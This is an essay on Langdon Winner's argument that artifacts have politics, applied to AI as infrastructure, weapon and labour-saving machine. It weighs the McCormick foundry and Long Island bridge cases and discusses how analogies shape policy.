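# Is AI Infrastructure, a Weapon or a Labour-Saving Machine? Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Applied to AI

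## What does it mean to say that a technology has politics?

In his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, published in *Daedalus* in 1980, the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines, structures and technical systems can embody forms of power in two ways. The design of a thing can settle a dispute among people, or a thing can seem to need a particular pattern of authority around it to work at all.

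People have since asked the same question about artificial intelligence (AI). Many arguments about AI already compare it to roads or the power grid, to nuclear weapons, or to the machines that replaced farm and factory workers, all of which Winner wrote about.

### What Winner meant

Winner uses "politics" to mean "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", along with what people do within them. Parties and elections are only a small part of that. A foundry and a ship's crew both have politics, because someone gives orders, others obey, and the terms can change. He uses "technology" to mean all of modern practical artifice, but he prefers to speak of particular technologies, by which he means pieces or systems of hardware, large or small. An artifact is therefore a made thing of any size, from one machine to a national railway.

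The general idea is older than Winner's essay. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964), a historian of cities and technology, divided the history of technology into two traditions. The democratic tradition was small in scale, relied mainly on human skill and animal energy, and remained under the direction of the craftsman or farmer. The authoritarian tradition began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised labourers into work armies. Mumford thought his own century had revived it in a far stronger form, and he called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of the age. Enthusiasts for technology also claimed that it had political effects, but they saw those effects as good, at various times crediting the factory, the telephone and television with spreading democracy.

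Both camps sorted technologies by their supposed politics, but neither explained in much detail how a technology could have any. Mumford even traced the danger to democracy to human compulsions older than the wheel, not to particular discoveries or inventions.

The natural objection is that only people have politics, so blaming the hardware looks like a way to avoid blaming whoever ordered it. Winner calls the theory behind this objection the social determination of technology. It holds that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, not the technology itself. He accepts much of this theory because it corrects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and then shapes society to fit. That view leaves out the people who decide what to fund, build and buy.

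But taken literally, social determination makes technical things irrelevant. It implies that once an investigator has found the power holders behind a change, nothing important remains to explain, and a reactor needs no more special study than a tax law does. Winner wants to complement the social history by also studying the characteristics of the object, such as what it costs and who is able to run it.

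### A design that settles a dispute

Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep buses out. His less famous factory example shows the mechanism more clearly.

In the mid-1880s the McCormick works in Chicago, which made horse-drawn harvesting machines, depended on a small group of skilled iron moulders. They prepared the sand moulds into which the foundry poured molten metal. Albert Parsons's *Victory in the McCormick's Strike* (1885) puts their number at 84 in a factory of about 1,600, and their average pay at about $18 a week, when labourers in the foundry got $1.25 a day. Parsons edited an anarchist newspaper and his report is openly partisan, but the figures, which come from a member of the strike committee, explain the moulders' leverage. Their department made all the iron that went into the machines,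 so about one-nineteenth of the workforce could stop the plant.

The moulders walked out in March 1885, after the company cut wages over the winter and refused to restore them. The cut was 15 per cent for pieceworkers, according to the committee member. In April the rest of the workforce joined the strike, strikers fought the company's Pinkerton guards in the street, and its young president, Cyrus McCormick II, gave in.

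By the end of that summer, McCormick had fitted out the foundry with pneumatic moulding machines that common labourers could operate, and had fired the troublesome moulders, according to Spectre's *What Happened at Harvester?* (2026), a history that draws on Toni Gilpin's book about the company. Winner, following the historian Robert Ozanne, writes that the machines were new and largely untested, and cost an estimated $500,000. They made worse castings than the old process at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone. The machines were a poor investment in efficiency, but they served McCormick's stated aim to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised the union.

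It is harder to say how much of this the machines caused. The evidence of a political motive is McCormick's remark, since the bad castings could also have come from buying untested equipment by mistake. The machines also did not destroy the union on their own. In February 1886, months after the switch, a workers' committee still felt strong enough to demand a large raise and the dismissal of five non-union moulders. According to Spectre, McCormick granted the raise, refused the dismissals, locked the workers out when they rejected the deal, and reopened two weeks later under police protection. The strike collapsed in the repression that followed the Haymarket bombing of 4 May. The *Encyclopedia of Chicago* also lists a severe national recession as part of the background.

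Most of this would not trouble Winner, who says himself that the machines make no sense apart from the history of the strikes and the police. The machines' specific contribution was that people without a moulder's training could run them. In a shop with no union, that might have meant little more than cheaper labour, but at McCormick's it took away the moulders' hold over production.

Most people accept that people can use a neutral tool for political ends, as when a candidate buys television time. The moulding machines were different because their political effect did not depend on what anyone made with them. It came with the decision to install machines of that design, before they had produced any castings.

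A technology can have politics without anyone intending it. In the 1970s the movement of disabled people in the United States pointed out that many ordinary things, including buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing fixtures, kept them from moving about freely and so shut them out of public life. Winner thinks these designs came more from long neglect than from any intention, but they still excluded people, and justice still required rebuilding them. He makes a similar argument about the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed. Nobody plotted against farmworkers, he argues, but agricultural research had favoured large growers for decades.

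A defender of social determination could reply that neglect excluded disabled people and the steps were merely a result of it. The best answer, which I think Winner's remarks on Moses imply, is that the steps can outlast the neglect. Winner wrote that Moses's public works would go on shaping New York long after Moses and his alliances had gone. Similarly, staircases can keep disabled people out after a city's attitudes toward them have changed, and attitudes alone can't explain that continued exclusion.

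### Ships, mills and railways

In all these cases, a similar device could have different effects, as when a ramp is built next to the steps. These technologies are flexible because their political effects depend on the design or arrangement people choose. Winner then considers a stronger claim, that some technologies allow no such choice, so adopting them means adopting a form of political life. He calls these technologies inherently political.

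The claim goes back to Plato's *Republic*, which argues that a large vessel at sea needs a firm hand, that sailors must therefore obey their captain, and that governing a state is rather like captaining a ship. The last step is an analogy, and a reader can reject it while accepting everything Plato says about ships.

In *On Authority*, an 1872 essay against the anarchists, Engels argued directly from the machinery instead of by analogy. Suppose, he wrote, that the revolution has happened and the workers own the cotton mill. The cotton must still pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms. An engineer must look after the steam engine, mechanics must make repairs, and labourers must carry the product from room to room. Because everything runs off the same steam, everyone has to start and stop at the same hours. The workers can set those hours themselves, but the hours then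 bind all of them. Smaller questions come up constantly, and someone has to decide those too. Engels concluded that authority, which he defined as the imposition of another's will on ours, survives the end of capitalism.

Engels lets a delegate or, "if possible", a majority vote decide the daily questions in a mill. On the railway, he accepts a committee that carries out the majority's decisions. He demands that everyone obey one person only on a ship in time of danger. Winner's summary, in which mill workers submit to "the persons in charge of factory operations", leaves out the vote. This matters because a mill can need binding rules without needing an unelected boss, and people who say that a technology "requires" central control often have evidence only that it needs binding rules.

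Karl Marx, Engels's ally, drew a different conclusion from the same kind of factory. In the first volume of *Capital*, he expected mechanisation to make the hierarchical division of labour obsolete.

Winner draws his most substantial modern evidence from the business historian Alfred Chandler, whose book *The Visible Hand* (1977) traces the rise of the large managed company. Running trains safely and on time over a wide territory, and maintaining the track, stations and engines, required managers and then executives to coordinate them. Small family firms, until then the usual form of business, mostly could not do this. Chandler concluded that the operating needs of railways "demanded" the first administrative hierarchies in American business.

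Winner accepts the evidence that large technical systems go well with hierarchy, but he does not conclude that they require it. He mentions car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible counterexamples without settling the matter, and he doubts that more data alone could settle it. "Required" here means practically necessary, which depends on how fast, cheap and safe people insist the system must be. A railway that gave its workers more say might run a little worse, and whether that would be acceptable is a moral question. Winner complains that in industrial societies the reply "that's no way to run a railroad" tends to end the discussion before anyone has considered that question.

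### Four versions of the claim

Winner makes two distinctions that people blur when they call a technology inherently political. First, a technology may require certain social conditions, as a car requires wheels, or it may only be strongly compatible with them. Second, those conditions may be internal to the system, among the people who operate it, or external, in the society around it. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of claim, though Winner does not lay them out in a grid.

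| | Internal: among those who run the system | External: in the wider society |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | Plato's ship at sea; Engels's cotton mill | Nuclear power, for critics who thought that relying on it safely might take a totalitarian state |
| **Strongly compatible** | Railways and managerial hierarchy, on Winner's cautious reading of Chandler | Solar power and local democracy |

Solar power shows why the weaker claim is worth stating separately. Its advocates in the 1970s argued that it suits a society that governs itself locally, not that it requires democracy. They said that spreading solar equipment widely makes more technical sense than building big central plants, and that communities find such equipment easier to understand and control. Winner was sympathetic but unconvinced. He thought the social results would depend on the particular hardware and on the institutions that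 delivered the energy. In his terms, solar power was a flexible technology that its advocates had mistaken for an inherently democratic one.

The line between internal and external is also less sharp than the table suggests. Winner notes that Americans had long accepted that democracy stops at the factory gates and assumed that this did no harm to the rest of public life. But he cites a study of business executives who thought the firm's pattern of authority was a good model for government. The atom bomb, which he regards as the clearest example of an inherently political artifact, raises the same worry, because a democracy that owns one has to keep the habits of the bomb's chain of command from spreading to the rest of public life.

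### Adopting a thing and designing it

People decide whether to have a technology at all, and then what form it will take. Winner's examples of the first decision include pesticides, dams, nuclear reactors and the supersonic airliner. His examples of the second are more mundane. After a utility wins permission for a power line, people can still fight over its route and the shape of its towers. After an organisation decides to install computers, they can fight over the programs and who gets access.

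Some of these later decisions matter a great deal. The historian David Noble compared two ways of automating machine tools, both using similar components. Under record/playback, the machine repeated the motions of a machinist who had made the part once by hand. Under numerical control, it followed instructions that a programmer could write away from the shop floor. The two methods did much the same cutting but divided power differently between machinists and managers.

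When a technology is inherently political, the decision that matters most is whether to adopt it, since no redesign will change its effects much. When it is flexible, it matters more who chooses the design. People can mistake either kind for the other. Winner thought that supporters of nuclear power were "dead wrong" to believe that better reactors would remove its social costs, and that some supporters of renewable energy were wrong to expect good politics to come with the equipment.

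People have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it. After that, they build structures, invest money and form habits around it, and changing the design gets harder until the alternatives are practically gone. Economists and historians call this lock-in. Winner compares early technical decisions to founding a state or passing a law because they set the terms under which later generations live, and he thinks they deserve the same scrutiny.

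Lock-in also makes Winner's main distinction harder to apply. Twenty years after a flexible technology arrives, its users may find one arrangement as unavoidable as having a captain on a ship. When someone says that a system requires a certain pattern of control, it is worth checking whether other patterns were possible before an early decision made them hard to adopt.

Winner concludes with what he calls a "both/and" position. Some technologies are flexible, others are close to intractable, and a single large system, such as a transport or communications network, can have parts of both kinds. Context also matters, because a ship at sea may need a captain, but a ship tied up at the dock needs only a caretaker.

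### Three things called AI

In the preface to a new edition of his essay collection *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) recalled that many social scientists had first dismissed his question as a blunder. Forty years later, he found it in debates about algorithms, robotics and AI, and feared that it had become a "weary truism". Scholars still use the question. In *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, a chapter in a volume on Winner's legacy, Williams (2026) asks what AI tools actually do and how they do it. But "AI" can refer to at least three artifacts, and Winner's method requires specifying which one is meant before the analysis begins.

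A data centre is a building full of specialised chips, with the power and cooling to run them. Developers use the chips to train a model, which means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on its training data, and then to run the model each time it answers someone. People usually call this computing power compute.

Another is the file of model weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Whoever holds the weights and has enough chips can run the model. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access through their own servers. Others publish them as open-weight models, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run these models on a classified network cut off from the outside world, with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate.

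However, a model file is not much use on its own. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) lists what else a user needs, including a registry for finding the model, a format that software can load, and a program to run it. A few organisations can end up controlling these even when the weights are free to all.

Most people think of AI as products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that take actions on a user's behalf. A company builds a product by adding instructions, an interface and rules to a model. *Agentic AI* (2026) applies Winner's essay to agents and locates their politics in the infrastructure they run on, the data they reason from and the objective someone has set for them. Control at a lower layer limits what is possible above it. For example, a company that changes how other programs plug into its web browser can weaken every blocking tool that depends on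 the browser without targeting any one of them. The wording of a model's answers can be political too. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that a neutral tone is itself a position, and traces the model's standpoint to its data, its developers and its company's guidelines.

These artifacts differ in how easily people can reverse the choices made about them, which is the difference Winner cared about. A company can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. Once built, a data centre stays in place for many years. A developer who has published a set of weights cannot recall the copies.

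Three comparisons recur in arguments about AI, and each fits some of these artifacts better than others. People who call AI infrastructure compare it to highways, electricity and public utilities, which the law requires to serve everyone on regulated terms. They look mostly at data centres and at who gets access, and they tend to assume that a society can design the system well or badly. People who compare AI to a weapon look at the weights, which are dangerous and could be copied by a thief, and they are drawn to the claim that only a tight chain of command can keep them safe, as with the atomic bomb. People who compare AI to labour-saving machines, like those in McCormick's foundry and California's tomato fields, look at products used in the workplace, at the people who lose jobs or bargaining power, and at whoever owns the machine. One company may own the data centre, the weights and the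 product, so people can make all three comparisons about the same AI system.

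## Were the low bridges built to keep buses out, and does the argument need them?

The low bridges of Long Island are Winner's best-known and most disputed example. People who compare AI with highways, weapons or farm machines all draw on his claim that a design can hold power over people, so it matters whether that claim depends on the bridges.

### The story and its witnesses

Robert Moses directed much of New York's road, bridge and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s. In 1925 he began the Southern State Parkway, one of several landscaped roads that took motorists from the city to Long Island's parks and beaches. Jones Beach, the park he prized most, opened in 1929. Winner wrote that some two hundred Long Island overpasses were very low, a few with only nine feet (2.7 m) of clearance at the kerb, because Moses wanted to discourage buses. By Winner's account, white people with cars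 could use the parkways, but the bridges kept out poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, because buses stood twelve feet (3.7 m) tall. Winner added that Moses also vetoed a railway extension to Jones Beach.

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. But Caro wrote that buses had to use local roads, which made the trips "discouragingly long and arduous", not that they could not reach the beach. He also wrote that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that Black groups who chartered buses found permits very hard to get, especially for Jones Beach. *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, a blog post by NYC Urbanism, reproduces the passage. If Caro was right about the permits, officials could have turned Black groups away however high the bridges were.

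The evidence that Moses intended the bridges to exclude anyone is thin. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews that Caro conducted decades after Moses built the parkways. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said that Moses told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, remembered measuring a bridge at eleven feet (3.4 m) at the kerb and said he knew at once what Moses had done. But Koppelman inferred the motive from the height, and only Shapiro claimed to know of an order. Joerges found no earlier source and suspected that none had ever existed.

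### The case against the story

Joerges's best objection is that Moses did not need low bridges to stop buses, because American parkways already barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. The ban went back to the nineteenth century, when park roads were open to light carriages but not to heavy wagons. Joerges found one exception, the memorial parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which was opened to buses only after a long and heated debate. Engineers who wrote to Joerges added that higher bridges would have cost much more.

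Shapiro gave Caro a possible answer to this. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023), a law school paper on American highways, reports his explanation that "you could change the legislation" but not a bridge once it was up. On this account, the low arches would keep buses out even if a later legislature lifted the ban. That would be a sensible reason to build them, but it comes from the same witness, so it makes his story more coherent without independently supporting it.

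Joerges also pointed out that there were other ways to the beaches. A railway had connected Manhattan with Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. This is a small problem for Caro, who had said that the buses took local roads, and a bigger one for the people who retold Winner. Joerges quoted an article by his own former student assistant, published in a leading German sociology journal, in which Moses is an architect, the bridges date from the 1930s, the parkways are the only route to the beaches, and Winner discovers the low clearances himself. None of this is in Winner's essay. Joerges compared these retellings to the children's game of Chinese whispers, in which a sentence changes as players pass it along.

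Buses did run to Jones Beach. In the summer of 1937 the North Shore Bus Company published a schedule with several daily services from Flushing, in Queens, according to an essay in the urban policy magazine City Journal. People without cars could therefore get there, but the schedule doesn't show how many poor families made the trip. Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses called the 80-cent one-way fare "a major deterrent" that sent low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead. Joerges accepts that the beach stayed white, though he thinks Black families had many reasons to go elsewhere.

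Fewer than 5 per cent of New Yorkers were Black in 1930 and very few were Latino, according to the City Journal essay, so a barrier to buses would have affected mostly working-class whites in the early years. A policy can still target a small group, but these figures fit a class barrier better than a racial one.

The sceptics also rely heavily on the Columbia University historian Kenneth Jackson. Jackson told Joerges that his students had checked episodes in Caro's book and that many looked doubtful or tendentious. In 2021 he told the *Washington Post* that Caro was wrong about the bridges, because Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of their design, had said the height was due to cost. A former student of Jackson's wrote the City Journal essay that repeats this. So the dispute over motive rests largely on two secondhand accounts, Caro's of what Shapiro said and Jackson's of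 what Vollmer said.

Jackson also co-edited, with Ballon, *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, a revisionist book based on a 2007 exhibition. They argue that Moses was effective within a system of constraints and had to trim his projects for objectors more often than people recognise. This is a good reason to doubt that his public works simply expressed his will. It has less bearing on the height of an arch, a detail that few objectors would have noticed.

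### Legend or parable?

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*. They knew of evidence in Moses's favour, which had circulated as folk knowledge at Brunel University since 1992, but they declined to use it to settle the matter. They thought Joerges, like Winner, was still arguing about what Moses had intended. They called the bridge story "a form of urban legend" that keeps changing and that nobody can conclusively debunk. They argued that artifacts are ambivalent in the same way, because people can always give rival accounts of what a thing does. They concluded that Winner's bridge example is itself an artifact, designed to block arguments about interpretation.

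In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges answered that he had never claimed to give the definitive history. He said he had chosen revisionist sources on Moses "with care" to argue against theories that explain social order as the result of someone's plan. This is a reason to read his history as one side's case. He also restated his two complaints about Winner, that teachers should handle parables carefully and that Winner's claim about artifacts is doubtful for any artifact, not only for these bridges.

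Joerges also rejected the label of urban legend, because urban legends have no author or documents behind them and this story has both. He pointed out that people who must decide what to do about an actual bridge need a version of the facts they can act on, not endless ambivalence.

He expected people to cite the story less and less. But in November 2021 the US transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, mentioned an underpass too low for a bus carrying mostly Black and Puerto Rican children to a New York beach, and said it "obviously reflects racism that went into those design choices". Republican politicians attacked him, several journalists defended him, and the *Washington Post* then asked historians whether the story was true. Woolgar and Cooper were right that the story would survive, but part of the dispute is about the height of the arches, which can be measured.

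### What the measurements show

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, published a comparison of the clearances in 2017. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021), he recorded the clearances of 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on three other parkways of the time and compared them with those of the 20 original structures on the Southern State. The average eastbound clearance on the Southern State was 107.6 inches (2.73 m), and four bridges had less than eight feet (2.4 m) of clearance. The averages on the other three parkways were 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 m.

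Moses's bridges were on average 21 to 40 cm lower than those on similar roads. This gives Shapiro some support, because if he had invented the order, there would be no particular reason to expect a difference. But Vollmer's explanation also predicts lower bridges if Moses was trying harder than other builders to save money, so the measurements can't show whether he ordered low bridges to exclude buses or to economise.

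Campanella gave evidence for both sides. He noted that the designers of the Southern State copied their bridges from earlier parkways in Westchester County, north of the city, which also had low arches, and that the ban on commercial traffic was part of the idea of a parkway as a kind of park. NYC Urbanism concludes from his figures, Shapiro's account and the railway veto that Moses likely ordered low bridges to keep out poorer and minority New Yorkers. The City Journal essay accepts the same figures but concludes that they prove nothing about prejudice.

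Neither conclusion deals with another problem in the figures. If buses stood twelve feet tall, as Winner wrote, then the average bridge on all four parkways was too low for them. The Southern State's lower average would have mattered only for vehicles roughly 2.7 to 3.1 m high. Averages are also a rough guide to access, since a single low bridge can close a route. The stone arches on parkways in the lower Hudson Valley, which includes Westchester, tend to have clearances of between 8 and 11 feet (2.4 to 3.4 m), according to a state-sponsored report quoted in Route Fifty's *New York State ‘Bridge Strikes’ Prompt New Detection Systems* (2015). Other designers' parkways also had this barrier, and at most Moses made it somewhat lower.

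### Which claim does Winner need?

People who argue about the bridges often fail to separate three claims: that Moses intended to exclude poor and Black people, that the bridges did exclude them, and that a design can exclude people.

The claim about Moses's intention has the weakest evidence. Joerges calls him a "structural racist", and the City Journal essay says he was certainly prejudiced. A racist motive is therefore believable, but his prejudice does not show why he chose a particular bridge height. Most likely, Moses wanted no commercial traffic on his parkways, buses included, and may have built the bridges low partly to keep it out permanently. Whether he had Black New Yorkers in mind remains unproved.

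The claim about exclusion is partly true, since the arches do stop tall vehicles. In April 2018 a bus carrying students home from spring break hit an overpass on the Southern State, seriously injuring six people and hurting 37 others. But in the 1920s and 1930s the legal ban would have kept a law-abiding bus company off the road anyway, so the height of the arches can't have added much. The whole arrangement, including the ban, the railway veto, the fares and perhaps the permits, gave drivers a pleasant route to the beach and everyone else a slower or more expensive one. Showing how many people that kept away would require passenger counts and journey times from the period.

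Winner's general argument needs only one real case of a design that excludes people, whether or not the exclusion was deliberate. Buildings that shut out disabled people therefore support it much better than the bridges do. A legal ban already kept buses off Long Island's parkways, whereas a flight of steps could keep a wheelchair user out of a public building that the law left open to everyone. The evidence for the steps also doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a conversation.

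Winner does lose something if the bridge story fails. He presented Moses's motive as an established fact, and the story made his point easy to grasp because readers can picture a planner building a prejudice into concrete. Joerges thought it was Winner's only immediately plausible case of a designer deliberately building a social aim into an object. McCormick's foundry is another candidate, although there too the machines worked alongside other forces. Joerges's wider charge, that control by design fails for "almost any randomly chosen physical set-up", is much harder to accept, and he concedes in a footnote that it is "peculiarly difficult" to give specific examples.

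Claims about AI divide in the same way, into claims about outcomes and claims about intentions. Outsiders can sometimes measure whether an AI system shuts people out, but showing that its developers wanted this requires documents or witnesses.

### Do only people have values?

Another objection would stand even if Moses had put his order in writing. Many people hold that tools are neutral and that only the people who use them do good or harm, as in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do." The American philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended this idea at length. He argues that a value is something a person or group endorses and acts on, and an object cannot endorse anything. He asks anyone who disagrees to point to the value in an overpass. They can point to its height, span and materials, but on his view any prejudice belonged to Moses.

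Pitt is right that concrete has no attitudes. If racism "went into" a design choice, as Buttigieg put it, it was in the people who made the choice, so nobody can establish it by measuring the bridge alone. But politics in Winner's sense is about power and authority, which an object can affect without valuing anything. Someone can accept everything Pitt says about values and still find that an overpass affects who can travel on a road.

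A defender of neutrality could reply that this makes the claim trivial, because everything has effects, often unequal ones. Mountains separate people too, and nobody calls a mountain political. The best answer is that people choose the height of an overpass and could have chosen another, so they can owe others a justification for it. As at McCormick's foundry, they made that choice before anyone used what they built, so an account that considers only good and bad uses leaves it out.

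### Does the power lie in the bridge?

The French sociologist Bruno Latour agreed with Winner that things matter, but, as Joerges summarises him, he thought their power comes from their connections with other things and people, not from the things themselves. Latour wrote that doors with automatic closers discriminate against very small and very old people, and against anyone carrying packages, which usually means employees in lower-paid jobs. Such a door is just as hard for a millionaire carrying boxes, and a low bridge obstructs a luxury coach as much as a city bus.

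On this view, a low arch keeps poor families from the beach only if buses are too tall to pass under it, few of the families own cars, there is no convenient train, and any alternative is slow or costly. Some of these conditions were already changing when Moses began building. The road historian Timothy Davis told Joerges that working-class Americans could buy cheap new and second-hand cars by the 1920s, and a family with a car could drive under the arches. The word "parkway" also mattered, because New York's highway law gave county supervisors a veto over where highways went but did not mention parkways. According to Caro, this meant there was no local check on where Moses put them.

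The architectural theorist Albena Yaneva makes a related complaint in *Can Things Be Devious By Design?*, a conversation published by the Canadian Centre for Architecture. She calls Winner's version of technology "anemic" because he discusses only the bridge's height and not its materials, construction or users.

Winner can accept much of this, since he also thought that context matters. Latour's view fits AI particularly well, because model weights do nothing by themselves. But some connections are much easier to change than others. A legislature could lift the ban on buses in a single session and a bus company could cut its fares overnight, but to raise the arches the state would have to rebuild them one by one. The height also limits the effect of the other conditions. If Moses had built every arch fourteen feet high, the bridges could not have blocked a twelve-foot bus, whatever the fares,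 permits and levels of car ownership.

Joerges goes further than Latour, arguing that what matters about a built space is who has the recognised right to use it, and that its physical form constrains people "only rarely and in the most trivial senses". The 2018 crash, almost a century after Moses began the road, is hard to reconcile with that claim. A police officer said that the driver "obviously wasn't aware of the parkway system" and its restrictions. A rule stops only drivers who know about it and choose to obey it, but the overpass stopped this one anyway.

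## How do analogies change judgements about a technology?

Most people who retell the story of the Long Island bridges mainly want to make a point about some other technology, and the bridges give them a case that is easy to picture. That is an argument by analogy, and so is the claim that AI is the new electricity or the new atomic bomb. Such arguments can persuade people even when they are unsound.

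### From shared features to a conclusion

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the form of arguments by analogy. A familiar case, the source, resembles a less familiar one, the target, in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. When someone says that AI is like nuclear weapons and therefore needs international inspectors, nuclear weapons are the source and AI is the target. The shared features might be great power and a tendency to spread from country to country, and the further feature is the need for inspectors.

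An argument by analogy usually doesn't prove its conclusion, and nobody has found an acceptable formal rule for telling good analogies from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that living creatures might well inhabit them. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin had listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and the fact that metals conduct it. He knew that pointed metal rods attract electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. Franklin was right. His argument was also better than Reid's, because Reid knew of only one inhabited planet and couldn't tell which of its features had anything to do with life.

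The British philosopher Mary Hesse gave a better account in 1966. She listed the features of the source and the target in two columns. The similarities run across the columns, but the argument also depends on a relation within the source column, between the shared features and the feature the argument infers in the target. Hesse required that relation to be causal. She also required some of the similarities to be observable, and she rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to the source.

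Bartha thinks these rules are on the right track but too strict. Franklin knew of no cause that linked his twelve properties to the pointed rods, and analogies in mathematics involve no observable similarities. Bartha instead asks for a clear connection, in the source, between what the two cases share and what the speaker wants to carry over, and for no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

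Lawyers often use this kind of reasoning. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in it. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair had made a lift collapse. A lift looks nothing like a bottle of ginger beer, but the same reasons applied. They did not apply to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects.

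According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), an analogy holds when two cases share a system of relations, whether or not their parts look alike. So a comparison between AI and highways doesn't fail just because software isn't made of concrete.

Even a good analogy may only show that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin thought the analogy with breeding domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then asked whether the hypothesis could explain many facts. People who argue from the history of a bomb or a highway to a law about AI often skip that test.

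### Five questions for a comparison with AI

Bartha's conditions need two additions before they are much use here. "AI" can mean a data centre, a file of weights or a product, and Winner made several different claims about technology and power. Anyone who compares AI with an older technology should therefore be able to answer five questions:

1. Which part of AI does the comparison concern?
2. Which of Winner's claims does it support: that people chose a design which favours one group, that the technology requires a particular pattern of power, or that it is merely compatible with one?
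3. What caused the political effect in the source?
4. Does AI have that cause too?
5. Which differences between the two cases would block the conclusion?

Suppose someone compares an AI coding assistant with the moulding machines at McCormick's foundry. The comparison concerns the product, not the weights or the data centre, and it treats adopting the product as a choice, since McCormick could have kept the old process. The machines weakened the union because they let common labourers replace skilled moulders, not because they worked well. To conclude that the assistant likewise weakens programmers' bargaining power, one has to show that it lets people without a programmer's training do the work, and that programmers' power came from being the only ones who could. The conclusion fails if only trained programmers can use the assistant well, but not because one machine handles iron and the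 other handles text.

The question about the cause takes the most work, because the popular version of a story often gets the cause wrong. Someone who cites the Long Island bridges to warn that AI systems could exclude people by design may be right about AI, but a legal ban probably did more than the bridges' design to keep buses away.

### Where analogies enter policy

In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas reviews 55 analogies for AI that experts, officials and the public have used. He groups them by what people think AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (evolution, autocomplete), how people relate to it (an animal, a slave), what they use it for, and its side effects (a pollutant). The weapon, the labour substitute and the new electricity are all analogies about use. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to ask about proliferation and races between states. Those who see it as a substitute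 for labour ask about retraining and compensation, and those who compare it to electricity ask how it will spread across the economy and who will gain.

Maas's list has a separate entry for AI as an enhancer of labour, with steroids and an "intelligence forklift" as examples, so people who compare AI to a machine at work still have to say whether the machine helps the worker or replaces them. The list's 55 entries do not include the public utility, which appears elsewhere in the review as a metaphor for data. Some people want to treat data as infrastructure that needs public investment and new institutions to look after it.

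Maas describes five stages at which an analogy can affect what happens to a technology. It can influence inventors and investors, as when the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. It can determine which academic fields study the technology, and so which harms they look for. It can help put an issue on the political agenda or keep it off. Campaigners who stressed the gruesome injuries that weapons cause helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but they have had less success against "killer robots". When officials draft a policy, the analogy affects which tools they consider. If they think of AI as a product, they turn to product-safety law, which doesn't address risks that arise while a developer is still building the system. Finally, judges use analogies to decide which existing law covers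 a new technology.

During several of these stages, the internet had several names at once. Maas quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who points out that "information superhighway" implied a nationally funded system under federal regulation, while "World Wide Web", a name for much the same network, suggested something that had grown by itself and nobody could regulate.

A copyright dispute shows how much can depend on the choice of analogy. Artists and others brought class actions over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, arguing that these were essentially "sophisticated collage tools" that stored compressed copies of the training images and combined them. Critics replied that the models store no such copies, and compared a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If that comparison is right, copyright law may not govern training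 at all, or training may count as fair use.

The five questions help here. The dispute is about the weights, and the collage comparison works only if the weights contain copies of the images. People can investigate whether they do, so the more vivid comparison shouldn't decide the dispute. Maas writes that in some sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems too generous, because the collage argument depends on a factual claim that could be false. Maas himself warns that an analogy can lead people to think a technology has characteristics it doesn't have.

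### Crime as a beast or a virus

None of this shows how strongly an analogy affects what people think. The best-known evidence is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a real wild beast or a real virus. Participants wanted to hunt the beast and then kill or cage it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach people better hygiene. The researchers then tested whether people would carry these responses over to crime.

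In one experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms, such as better schools or less poverty. In a second experiment, with 253 American adults online, the two reports differed by a single word, and the shares proposing enforcement were 71 and 54 per cent.

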